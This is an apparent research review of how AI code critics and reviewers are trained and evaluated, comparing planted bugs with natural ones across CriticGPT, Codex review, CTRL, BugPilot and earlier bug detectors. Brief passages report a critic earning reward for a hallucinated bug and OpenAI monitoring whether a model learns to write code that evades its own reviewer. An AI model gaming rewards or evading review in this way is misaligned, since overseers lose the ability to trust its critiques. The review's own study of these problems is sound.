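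The comparison is still of some practical use to OpenAI because re-rating takes people's time. Contractors lowered about 24 ratings per 100 reviews when the critic chose the answers and explained its criticism, compared with about 6 otherwise. However, they found no substantial problem in roughly three in four flagged answers. The researchers could raise the chance of catching a problem and reduce hallucinations by sending contractors the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores.

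Most of the audited answers were not code. The audit is therefore decent evidence that a critic trained on code can find errors in other kinds of answers, but McAleese and colleagues give no separate figure for the code. They also report no matching audit with ordinary ChatGPT as the critic, so it is unclear how much the training on planted bugs contributed.

### Competition programs

The competition experiment described earlier used tests rather than contractors' opinions to decide which of two programs was faulty. The problems resembled those in DeepMind's Code Contests, a collection of programming competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing program and could not run code.

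Guessing is right half the time, so a score above 50% means that the contractor can tell good code from bad. Raters need the same skill in RLHF, and the main experiments measured it only indirectly. Contractors' accuracy fell sharply from the easiest problems to the hardest. They were slightly more accurate when they also saw a critique of each program, but the difference was not statistically significant.

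The researchers attributed this to ChatGPT having many attempts at each problem while the critic had only one. If ChatGPT solves a problem on 2% of attempts, it needs 50 attempts on average to produce one passing program. Easier problems would have needed fewer attempts, but contractors could have spotted the right program unaided. The critic also came from the same model family, so it may have been unable to work out what a correct solution looked like.

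The researchers tested an early critic that was as large as GPT-4 but did not use FSBS, and they did not seriously study whether more computing power would help it. The result therefore doesn't show that the finished CriticGPT would have failed.

Competition problems are also much harder than most of what people ask chatbots, and contractors in the main experiments could run the code. Still, this was the setting where McAleese and colleagues could directly check whether critiques lead to more accurate judgements, and they found no clear benefit. This result should lower our confidence in their assumption that catching more bugs leads to better ratings, at least for hard problems.

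### A reviewer in daily use

In September 2025, OpenAI announced a coding model, GPT-5-Codex, in *Introducing upgrades to Codex*. OpenAI said it had trained the model specifically to review code and find critical flaws, and that the model reads through a project and runs its tests while reviewing. In December, Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, described with colleagues what OpenAI had learned from using the model.

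CriticGPT was unsuitable for deployment partly because it saw only a single block of code. Trębacz and colleagues tested a GPT-5 reviewer that could read the whole project and run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw little beyond the changed lines. Further training for code review improved the results again.

#### When a comment is worth making

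Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let p be the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

or, rearranged, if

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. A bug that would waste two hours later is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 21% sure of it. For a flaw that would waste 12 minutes, the reviewer should be at least 94% sure. A flaw that would waste only five minutes isn't worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes longer. This is why the post says that pointing out a typo in someone's personal research notebook may do more harm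 than good.

Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalled several occasions when a comment on her own code looked wrong and she found that it was right only after an hour of digging. If checking takes an hour, the required confidence for the two-hour bug rises from 21% to 57%. She also said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. That is a reason to be cautious about any score that depends on outside raters.

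The reviewer favours precision over recall because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite for automatic checks during training, which should catch as many mistakes as possible even if they are oversensitive. CriticGPT's intended use falls somewhere between these two. Its readers were paid to check its comments, so they would not switch it off, but false alarms could still distort their ratings.

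#### How developers responded

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

As with other reviewers, neither percentage measures precision. The lower figure for Codex-written code could mean that more of the comments were wrong or trivial, or that people care less about polishing code they did not write. The 64% of Codex-written pull requests without comments may have had no serious bugs, or the reviewer may have missed serious bugs or been too unsure to report them.

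Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive and that fewer merged pull requests (those accepted into the project) later needed a bug fix. The drop in later fixes is more relevant to missed bugs, but they give no figures for it, and other things may have changed at OpenAI during the same period.

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 public Python projects on GitHub. Developers marked 54.8% of the 2,267 Codex comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub Copilot. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so the Codex figure is only a rough comparison with OpenAI's own figure and does not confirm it.

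The lower rate also doesn't make Codex the worst reviewer of the three. About 89% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects, while Copilot's included many on documentation and alternative approaches, which may be easier to accept. Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that remained unresolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment. In 112, the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was incorrect. Most unresolved comments got no reply, so we don't know why developers left them unresolved.

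#### Weaker on its own code

Trębacz and colleagues studied how much computation a code review needs. They collected issues that an earlier reviewer model had reported in OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed, then measured how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex, a later model, found with different amounts of computation. It found a large share of the serious issues with far less computation than writing the code had taken. But its recall was lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex-written code as the amount of computation decreased.

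A related model had already found every bug in this test, so recall is probably higher than it would be on bugs that both people and models had missed. The gap between Codex-written and human-written code is more informative, because both sets share this bias. The gap could arise because Codex's mistakes are subtler, or because the reviewer and the code writer are the same model given different tasks and so may share blind spots.

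Trębacz and colleagues monitor whether the model learns to write code that evades its own review. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues on the two kinds of code. So far, they judge it similarly effective on both.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer was trained on planted bugs. Its record is therefore evidence about how well a trained model catches natural bugs, but not about whether skill learned from planted bugs carries over to natural ones.

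### Bugs that escaped human review

Benchmarks from 2026 can compare AI reviewers from different companies, but some test only for problems that people had already noticed. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 234 comments by human reviewers on 184 pull requests into automatic tests. An AI reviewer comments on the original code, a separate coding model revises the code using those comments, and the reviewer gets credit if the revised code passes the test.

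Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, the open-source PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. Together, the four passed 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100%, but only because the tests come from their comments and the researchers kept only the comments that the coding model could use to pass the corresponding test.

An AI reviewer can notice a problem and still fail the test. In one case, a human reviewer objected to a database field's length limit and asked for a type without one. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed. This test, like about 82% of them, inspects the code's text or structure instead of running it. On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%, so Codex's last place comes entirely from the other tests.

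Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests to find out what they were reporting instead, and judged 77 (84%) useful. That suggests AI reviewers often raise valid points that people did not, though "useful" included suggested improvements as well as bugs, and six pull requests is a very small sample.

A reviewer can also write mostly useful comments and still miss nearly all the known bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira and colleagues tested reviewers on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that someone later fixed. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of these bugs, although automated judges rated 78% of its comments useful. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third.

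#### Caught before or after merging

Yang and colleagues compared bugs that human reviewers had caught with bugs they had missed. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In about half, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the pull request was merged. In the rest, the bug was found only after merging, and the researchers traced the later fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug. Three language models judged whether any of an AI reviewer's five most important findings matched the known bug.

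| Bugs found in the top five findings | People caught it before merging | People found it after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the bugs that had escaped human review. This supports the earlier concern that scores on Human Detected Bugs overstate how well critics do on the bugs that raters miss. The two groups of bugs may differ in other ways too, and even the group that escaped review contains only bugs that somebody eventually found.

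But a model that finds 64% of the bugs that human reviewers missed could help them. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs. This figure adds the model's catches among the missed bugs to the half that people had already caught. Nobody tested people working with the model. They might have wrongly dismissed some of its findings or reviewed less carefully.

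The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 reported an average of 6.8 findings on the pull requests whose bugs surfaced after merging, and the researchers checked only whether one of its findings matched the known bug. The others may be real bugs, trivial complaints or mistakes.

Asking for more findings helped some models, much as FSBS helped CriticGPT. The standard instructions were to report only important problems. When Yang and colleagues asked for a more comprehensive review and ranked the findings by severity, GPT-5.6 Sol's catch rate on the bugs found after merging rose from 49% to 54%, even though only its top five findings counted. So a reviewer that limits its comments leaves out some real bugs. Claude Opus 5, which already wrote more, did not improve.

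Catch rates were up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from two private company projects than on tasks from public projects. The bug was visible in the changed lines in 22.8% of the private tasks, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and Yang and colleagues estimate that this explains about a fifth of the gap. The private code could not have been in the models' training data, so some of their success on public projects may come from having been trained on the code or even on the later fix.

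When the models missed a bug, they had usually opened the faulty file. They opened it in 95.6% of all reviews and reported some problem in it in 80.2%, but identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their effort reading and searching, and only about 8% of their steps ran any code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the code did something else. Every model whose review the researchers examined approved the condition because it relied on those statements.

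## What earlier bug detectors showed about planted and real bugs

Researchers encountered the difference between planted and natural bugs years before CriticGPT, with much smaller models. Their bug detectors took one function at a time and classified it as buggy or correct. Most also identified the faulty word and suggested a replacement. Large collections of real bugs were scarce, so the researchers usually trained these detectors on working code after a program had planted bugs in it.

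*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) investigates why detectors that scored above 90% on planted bugs were nearly useless on real projects. It compares two detectors that differ only in the kind of bug used in the last stage of training, a comparison that the work on CriticGPT lacks.

### One wrong word

He et al. studied three types of bug in Python: misused variables, wrong operators (such as `!=` instead of `==`) and swapped arguments. The following variable misuse comes from a real project and is shortened from an example in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* by Richter and Wehrheim (2022).

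```python
for patch in applied:
    patches.remove(applied)
```

The loop goes through the patches a program has already applied and should remove each one from the list `patches`. The second line tries to remove the whole collection `applied` instead of the single `patch`, so replacing `applied` with `patch` there fixes the bug.

A program plants such a bug by replacing one use of a variable in a correct function with another variable chosen at random. This is easy, but it can produce mistakes that a programmer would notice at once, such as a number where the code needs a list. Type checkers catch such mismatches automatically, and *The Power of Types* warns that training on bugs they would catch can make a detector concentrate on the wrong kind of bug.

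He and colleagues found real bugs by searching the history of GitHub projects for changes that fixed one of the three mistakes. Their test set for variable misuse had 336 real bugs and 61,539 other functions from the same projects. They assumed the other functions were correct, so a few of the "false alarms" below may be real bugs.

### Where the performance went

One detector was built from CuBERT, a language model with 340 million parameters pretrained on a large amount of source code. It learned to detect variable misuse from equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a planted bug. On a test set made the same way, with 336 of each, it was close to perfect.

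Replacing the 336 planted bugs in the test with the 336 real ones lowered recall by 56 percentage points and precision by 7. The correct functions in the test stayed the same, so the detector raised the same false alarms. Precision fell only because the detector made fewer correct reports.

Finally, they added the rest of the 61,539 correct functions. The bugs stayed the same, so recall did too, but precision dropped to 3%.

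A similar detector, also trained only on planted bugs, had a published recall of 35.4%, so it found about 119 of the 336 bugs. Its precision was 3.4%, which means it also raised about 3,350 false alarms. It raised that many even though it flagged only 5.4% of correct functions, or about one in 18.

If r is recall, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of functions that have a bug, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

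With equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, this detector would have a precision of 87%. In the realistic test set, where about one function in 184 has a known bug, its precision is 3.4%. He et al. also cite an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. At that rate, its precision would be about 0.3%.

The formula applies to any reviewer, including CriticGPT, whose main tests contained no correct programs.

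### Planted bugs first, real bugs second

To address this, He and colleagues trained the detector in two stages. The first used about 147,000 correct functions, each paired with a copy that had a planted bug. The second used only 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions, so that the detector also learned how rare bugs are. The table compares this method with four alternatives on variable misuse. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

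| Training data | Precision | Recall | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 119 | about 3,350 |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Planted and real bugs mixed | 5.7% | 24.1% | 81 | about 1,350 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs among many correct functions | 35.6% | 6.3% | 21 | 38 |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs among many correct functions | 64.8% | 13.7% | 46 | 25 |

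The detector trained only on real bugs labeled every function correct. That label was right for 99.5% of its training data, and 626 bugs were evidently too few for it to learn to distinguish buggy functions from correct ones. Training on planted and real bugs together also worked poorly, probably because planted bugs outnumbered real ones by more than 200 to 1.

The last two rows differ only in the kind of bug used in the second stage. Training on real bugs instead of planted ones more than doubled the number of bugs found and reduced false alarms by about a third. This is good evidence that randomly planted bugs are a poor substitute for the same number of real ones. But planted bugs were still necessary, because the detector found nothing without the first stage.

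Most of the reduction in false alarms, from about 3,350 to 38, came from adding many correct functions, and no real bugs, to the second stage. This change also made the detector report far fewer bugs. Even the best version found fewer than half as many as the one trained only on planted bugs.

To check whether two-stage training had improved the detector or only made it report fewer bugs, He and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall across every possible threshold for reporting a bug. For variable misuse and wrong operators, the detector trained in two stages scored three to four times as high as those trained on planted bugs alone or on the mixture, so it had become better at telling buggy functions from correct ones. For swapped arguments, two-stage training had no clear advantage on this measure. The detector's precision there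 was 73.7%, but it found only 5.7% of the bugs.

The results for wrong operators were better. Training only on real bugs worked reasonably well, with 47.7% precision and 25.9% recall. Two-stage training raised precision from 9.7% to 52.3%, while recall fell only from 49.1% to 44.0%.

This may be partly because many of the "real bugs" were easy to learn. When the researchers ran the operator detector on current projects and read 100 of its warnings, they found six bugs, 80 lapses in code quality and 14 false alarms. A typical lapse was comparing a value with `None` using `==` instead of Python's conventional `is`. Developers had corrected such lapses before, so the set of "real bugs" included them too. The variable-misuse detector did much better, with 50 bugs and 10 quality problems among 100 warnings.

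Richter and Wehrheim found the same pattern with far more real bugs. They trained a model on planted bugs, then on about 33,000 real bug fixes. It both located and correctly repaired 39.0% of the real bugs they tested it on, compared with 25.1% after training only on planted bugs and 12.7% after training only on real ones. Its success rate on planted bugs fell from 77.4% to 67.1%. They suggest it forgot patterns that helped only with planted bugs.

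The kind of code in which real bugs occur explains little of the benefit of training on them. Richter and Wehrheim tested this by taking functions that had once contained a real bug, applying the fix, and planting a random bug instead. A second stage of training on these functions raised the success rate on real bugs only from 25.1% to 27.7%.

The planted and natural bugs in this experiment were all one-word mistakes of the same few types. So even if contractors had planted every type of bug ChatGPT makes, in the right proportions, the planted bugs could still have differed from natural ones in ways that matter for training.

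### Planting harder bugs

CriticGPT's contractors tried to plant bugs that a critic would miss. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) had automated a similar contest in a system called BugLab. One model, the selector, chooses an edit that introduces a bug, and another, the detector, is trained to find and repair it. The selector learns to choose edits that the detector handles badly.

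Training the detector on the selector's edits instead of random ones raised its accuracy on 2,374 real bugs from 21.2% to 24.2%, but hardly changed its accuracy on randomly planted bugs (69.4% to 69.6%). *DeepMutants* (2021) also reports a 5.82% gain on real bugs from training on planted bugs that fit their context better. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the effort to make CriticGPT's planted bugs subtle helped it catch natural bugs too.

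BugLab's best detector still did much worse on real bugs than on planted ones, scoring 26.4% against 70.3%, mainly because it had trouble finding the real ones. When told where a bug was, it chose the right repair for 84.5% of planted bugs and 72.0% of real ones. Without that help, it located 33.5% of the real bugs, compared with 81.1% on the planted test, which also included some correct functions. The researchers also ran it on popular Python packages and checked 1,000 of its warnings, of which 19 were real bugs.

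Allamanis and colleagues concluded that the selector's bugs were hard to find but "not necessarily realistic". Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the selector's bugs but 11.9% of the real ones, while wrong comparison operators made up 7.4% of the selector's bugs and 17.1% of the real ones. McAleese and colleagues do not give such a breakdown for CriticGPT.

Some of the selector's edits were not bugs. For example, Python's `find` method returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns a lower number, so changing `== -1` to `<= -1` in a check of its result makes no difference. The detector learned from such edits to report harmless code. Harmless edits should have been rarer in CriticGPT's training data, because the contractors had to explain what was wrong with each program they edited.

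### Training on real bugs and testing on planted ones

In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented BugFarm, a tool that uses a language model to plant bugs in Java code. They also studied the opposite direction, training three small language models on real bugs and testing them on bugs planted by BugFarm and two other tools. These models were 49% to 58% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained on one tool's planted bugs were 69% to 78% accurate on another tool's.

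The researchers suggest that real and planted bugs differ in nature, but note that the two came from different projects. They do not report how the models trained on real bugs performed on other real bugs. Those models may have learned little about any bugs, so their results are weak evidence about transfer.

### Newer language models

Recent language models' catch rates seem to fall less when natural bugs replace planted ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, this change lowered the average catch rate of twelve models by only about four percentage points, compared with 56 for the same change in He and colleagues' test. These models are much larger than CuBERT, and nobody had trained them specifically on that kind of planted bug, so they were less likely to be biased towards it.

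The twelve models still raised many false alarms, rejecting about 22% of the correct versions of the same hardware designs. On code with the same proportion of bugs as He and colleagues' realistic test set, their precision would be only about 2%, no better than that of the 2022 detector trained on planted bugs. Claude Haiku 5.5, among the best models, rejected 1.8% of the correct designs in the full benchmark, which would give a precision of about 23%.

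*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five language models as code reviewers. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when the test included only real samples. The paper argues that planted bugs are easier to detect because they are familiar, unambiguous and confined to a few lines.

That explanation is plausible, but F1 can also fall for other reasons. A higher proportion of correct functions would by itself lower the F1 score of He and colleagues' planted-only detector from about 0.50 to 0.06. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* also found that F1 was 15 times lower on large sets of changes, so part of the drop could come from the size of the real changes rather than the nature of their bugs.

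Language models can also plant more convincing bugs than random substitution does. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience tried to tell model-made bugs from real ones and were right only 55% of the time.

However, bugs that look real to people are not necessarily equally good for training. *RXSynth* cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which a small set of planted bugs, chosen because they resembled real ones, could train a detector better than a larger unfiltered set. In another of their experiments, using all the planted bugs could make the detector worse.

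Nobody seems to have published a study that repeats He and colleagues' two-stage comparison on a large model that writes critiques. Sonwane and colleagues' comparison of deliberate and accidental bugs comes closest, but it concerns agents that repair code.

### What carries over to CriticGPT

The early detectors' results give good reason to expect a critic to do somewhat worse on natural bugs than on planted ones, but we can't use them to estimate how much worse CriticGPT did. The planted bugs in that earlier work were mostly random changes to a word or two. CriticGPT's contractors could change whatever they liked, and they understood the program well enough to hide a bug in it. The contractors' bugs were probably closer to natural ones, although McAleese and colleagues still found the two quite different.

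The models also differed in what they had to learn from planted bugs. CuBERT had to learn what a bug looks like. ChatGPT already caught many of the contractors' bugs without special training, so CriticGPT needed planted bugs more for learning which problems to report than for learning to recognize bugs.

Results from He and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier training matters. The team gave the same two-stage training to a graph neural network, which represents code as a web of related parts, without first training it on a large body of code. It found 1.2% of the real variable misuses, compared with 13.7% for the CuBERT-based model. CriticGPT started with far broader knowledge than either model.

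Another difference is that a classifier is scored as correct for calling a buggy function buggy, even if it relied on a trace of the edit that planted the bug, while a critic has to describe the fault. In *RTLReviewBench*, one of the weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Across all twelve models, though, 94% of correct verdicts came with an explanation of the real fault, so the distinction matters less for most current models.

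The failure of mixed training is also only weak evidence against CriticGPT's mixture of tampered and unmodified programs. In He and colleagues' mixed training, planted bugs far outnumbered real ones. About 44% of CriticGPT's training programs were unmodified, though many of those may have had no serious bug.

The most useful idea for code critics is to train on planted bugs first and then on natural bugs with descriptions, which McAleese et al. do not report trying. He et al. needed only 626 real bugs for their second stage of training on variable misuse, but a critic that has to handle every kind of bug would probably need more.

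## Training on mistakes that models make unprompted

Natural bugs are easy to collect when every problem comes with tests. A language model writes programs to solve the problems, and the programs that fail the tests contain natural bugs, which no human rater had to notice. Critics could train on these bugs in a second stage, after inserted bugs, or train on them instead of inserted bugs.

A failed test doesn't include the written bug description that CriticGPT's contractors used to check critiques, so researchers who rely on tests need another way to tell good critiques from bad ones.

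### Rewarding advice that works

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, judged a critique by whether it helped a model fix a program. In their method, CTRL, a generator model writes a program and a critic model critiques it without seeing the tests. The generator revises the program, and the critic earns a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.

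In one published sample, the task was to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The generator's program also required even numbers at the even positions. Python counts positions from 0, so the list [3, 1, 5, 7] should pass, but the program rejects it because position 0 holds a 3. The critic explained the mistake and suggested checking only the odd positions. The program was based on a misreading of the request, a kind of error that CriticGPT's contractors may rarely have inserted.

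Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's open 32-billion-parameter model, and training changed only the critic. The researchers used 18,820 problems from programming competitions and similar sites, after removing malformed problems and 47 that overlapped with their benchmarks.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote critiques with the help of test results, such as a failing input and the expected output, and then learned to write the same critiques without that help. This stage was not enough on its own, because the critic's advice fixed the program on 3.5% of hard competition problems but broke a working one on 3.0%.

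The second stage was reinforcement learning. The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm used for CriticGPT, but found it unstable here. They switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several critiques of the same program. Each critique's reward is converted to

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight critiques lead to a passing program, those two get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. After this stage, its critiques fixed the program on 4.7% of problems and broke a working program on 0.9%.

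The second number matters because some of the generator's first attempts are already correct. A critic that reports a nonexistent fault in a correct program may cause the generator to break it, in which case the critic loses the reward. CTRL therefore also trains the critic on correct programs, with a direct penalty for harmful false alarms.

Suppose that in each round of critique and revision, a correct program stays correct with probability c and a wrong one becomes correct with probability w. After many rounds, the share of correct programs settles at

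w / (w + 1 − c)

Xie and colleagues simulated a strong critic with c = 0.9 and w = 0.3, for which this share is 75%. If the critic fixed the same proportion of wrong programs but broke 30% of the correct ones each round instead of 10%, the share would be 50%.

### Did the critic help stronger models?

The table shows how often programs passed all the tests, before any critique and after five rounds. CodeContests has hard competition problems, LiveCodeBench has more recent ones, and MBPP+ has short, basic tasks.

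| Generator and critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no critique | 7.9% | 30.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained Qwen critic | 9.2% | 29.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, GPT-4o critic | 12.5% | 32.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CTRL critic | 16.2% | 33.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, no critique | 20.6% | 32.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, untrained Qwen critic | 19.5% | 35.5% | 76.1% |
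| GPT-4o, GPT-4o critic | 20.6% | 35.2% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o, CTRL critic | 25.5% | 34.1% | 77.9% |

The trained critic doubled Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate on CodeContests, partly because its advice broke fewer correct programs. Over five rounds, advice from the trained critic broke about 11% of the programs that were correct at first, compared with about 31% for the untrained critic.

The CTRL critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model, on CodeContests, where GPT-4o gained nothing from criticising itself. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did slightly better with either untrained critic than with CTRL, but the percentages imply a test of about 112 problems, so the gap is only one or two. The evidence that CTRL helps a stronger generator more than an untrained critic does therefore comes mainly from CodeContests. Uneven results with another generator are not surprising, because the critic was trained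 only on Qwen2.5-Coder's mistakes, and Gao and colleagues found that different models tend to make different bugs.

CTRL also addresses the concern that a critic misses the same mistakes as the model whose code it reviews. Before training, one round of Qwen2.5-Coder's critiques of its own code raised its CodeContests pass rate only from 7.9% to 8.4%. After training, one round raised it to 11.8%, the same rate as with critiques from an untrained model that had seen the test results. So a critic can learn to find at least some mistakes that it would otherwise have accepted.

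These results look better than those of McAleese and colleagues' experiment on similar competition problems, in which an early critic did not significantly help contractors. But the contractors had to judge finished programs, while the generator in CTRL only had to write a better one. Advice can help a generator improve a program even if it doesn't describe the bug correctly.

### False claims that still earn a reward

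Another published sample from CTRL shows how this can happen. The task was to count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it double-counts any substring that meets both. For the string "10" and k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3.

The critique mentioned the overlap but also falsely claimed that the program did not consider every possible substring. It then recommended checking each substring with nested loops. This method is slow but gives the right count, so a revision that used it would pass unless it ran out of time. If it passed, the critic would earn the full reward despite the hallucinated bug.

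On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs timed out after a critique from CTRL, up from 10.5% before. The revised programs also differed more from the originals than they did after the untrained model's critiques. One of the hints in the first stage of training recommended asking for a fresh start when a program failed every test. This may be good advice for a generator, but a rater judging the existing program needs to know what is wrong with it. Xie and colleagues did not test whether their critic helps people.

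In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward. Their model judged whether another model's program was correct and earned a reward if its verdict matched the test results, whatever its reasons. They counted programs that passed more than 80% of the tests as correct, so some programs labelled correct had real bugs. Replacing 20% of a small model's ordinary coding practice with this task raised its LiveCodeBench score from 56.6% to 59.0%. But the model did not become a reliable critic of finished programs, and its results did not improve when it wrote ten solutions per problem and chose among them using 64 critiques of each.

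### Accidental bugs against deliberate ones

CTRL did not include a critic trained on planted bugs, so it can't show which kind of bug is better for training. The closest comparison is in *BugPilot*, where Sonwane and colleagues trained agents to repair bugs rather than describe them.

Researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to create bugs in 128 Python projects in two ways. They told it to insert a bug, or they told it to invent and build a new feature without breaking existing ones. If the new feature made an existing test fail, they kept the result as a bug. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 repair bugs of both kinds and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate records of the successful repairs.

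Before this comparison, Qwen3-32B had already been trained on 5,621 repairs from two older collections. R2E-Gym makes bugs by undoing changes people had made to real projects, and SWE-smith uses rules and language models to insert them. For each version of the model, the researchers then added about 1,200 repairs of one kind and tested the result three times on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench.

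| Extra training data | Average solved | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 37.0% |
| More from R2E-Gym | 50.7% | 36.6% |
| More from SWE-smith | 50.5% | 36.6% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% | 33.0% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% | 39.4% |

Training on the deliberate bugs did not raise the average, while training on the accidental ones raised it by two percentage points. This fits the results for the earlier detectors, which improved more from a second stage of training on real bugs than from one on planted bugs.

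Two points is only about ten problems, though. Chance variation between runs gives this gap a standard error of about 1.1 points, judging by how often each version solved a problem in some runs but not in others. That makes the gap a little under two standard errors, before allowing for chance variation in the training itself. A smaller model with 14 billion parameters fell from 41.1% to 40.4% with the same training on accidental bugs, but reached 42.2% when the researchers used reinforcement learning on those bugs instead.

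The base training also included many planted bugs, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding accidental ones. A model trained on accidental bugs alone might do better or worse.

The accidental bugs came from larger changes than the deliberate ones and were harder to repair. Building a feature changed an average of 4.2 files, compared with 1.3 for a deliberate bug, and the changes were about ten times as long. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the deliberate ones. The benefit of training on accidental bugs could therefore come from practising harder repairs across several files, regardless of intent.

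The instructions for the deliberate bugs were also unusual in calling for faults that careful reading could not reliably reveal. They suggested causes such as objects that share a list by mistake, as in the n_lists example. Most of the resulting bugs were of this sort or involved inconsistent stored data. Sonwane and colleagues found that the accidental bugs had a more natural mix of types, but the deliberate ones were closer in size to those in SWE-bench Verified. A broader request for deliberate bugs might have produced better training data.

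OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82. With so many faulty problems, a lead of ten is hard to trust, although there is no obvious reason why the flaws would favour training on accidental bugs, since all the versions of Qwen3-32B faced them.

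### Making planted bugs more lifelike

Models may also plant better bugs if they first learn from real mistakes. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid faults they saw in earlier bug collections. In one, GPT-4 had sometimes added comments revealing the bug, and 832 of the 1,414 Python programs were not valid Python.

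The researchers collected 10,310 pairs of programs from a coding competition archive. Each pair had one accepted and one rejected attempt by the same person at the same problem. They trained a model to turn the accepted program into the rejected one by writing only the difference between them, called a diff. Models that had to write out the whole program often returned it unchanged.

The trained model made ten attempts to plant a bug in each of 3,438 correct programs. After removing duplicates, invalid code, overly large changes and programs that still passed their tests, the researchers had 12,629 buggy programs, about 37% of the attempts. Training on these programs made four small models, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters, better at repairing code. However, one of the two benchmarks, HumanEvalFix, consists of bugs planted in correct programs, so the improvement on it is not evidence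 of transfer to natural bugs.

The selection of pairs also left out some natural mistakes, such as forgotten checks, because a pair counted only if its diff both added and removed lines. Forgetting a check is a common way to miss a corner case, so a critic trained on the selected bugs might get too little practice with such mistakes.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model both plant and repair bugs. When they merely asked it for bugs, it settled into trivial one-line changes. They got better training data by having it remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for planting a valid bug was

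1 − 1.8s

when some attempts succeeded and others failed, and −0.8 when all of them did one or the other. A bug repaired in a quarter of attempts thus earned 0.55, and one repaired in half of them only 0.1. This favours harder bugs than the loose check on CriticGPT's contractors did, but still penalises those that the model can never repair.

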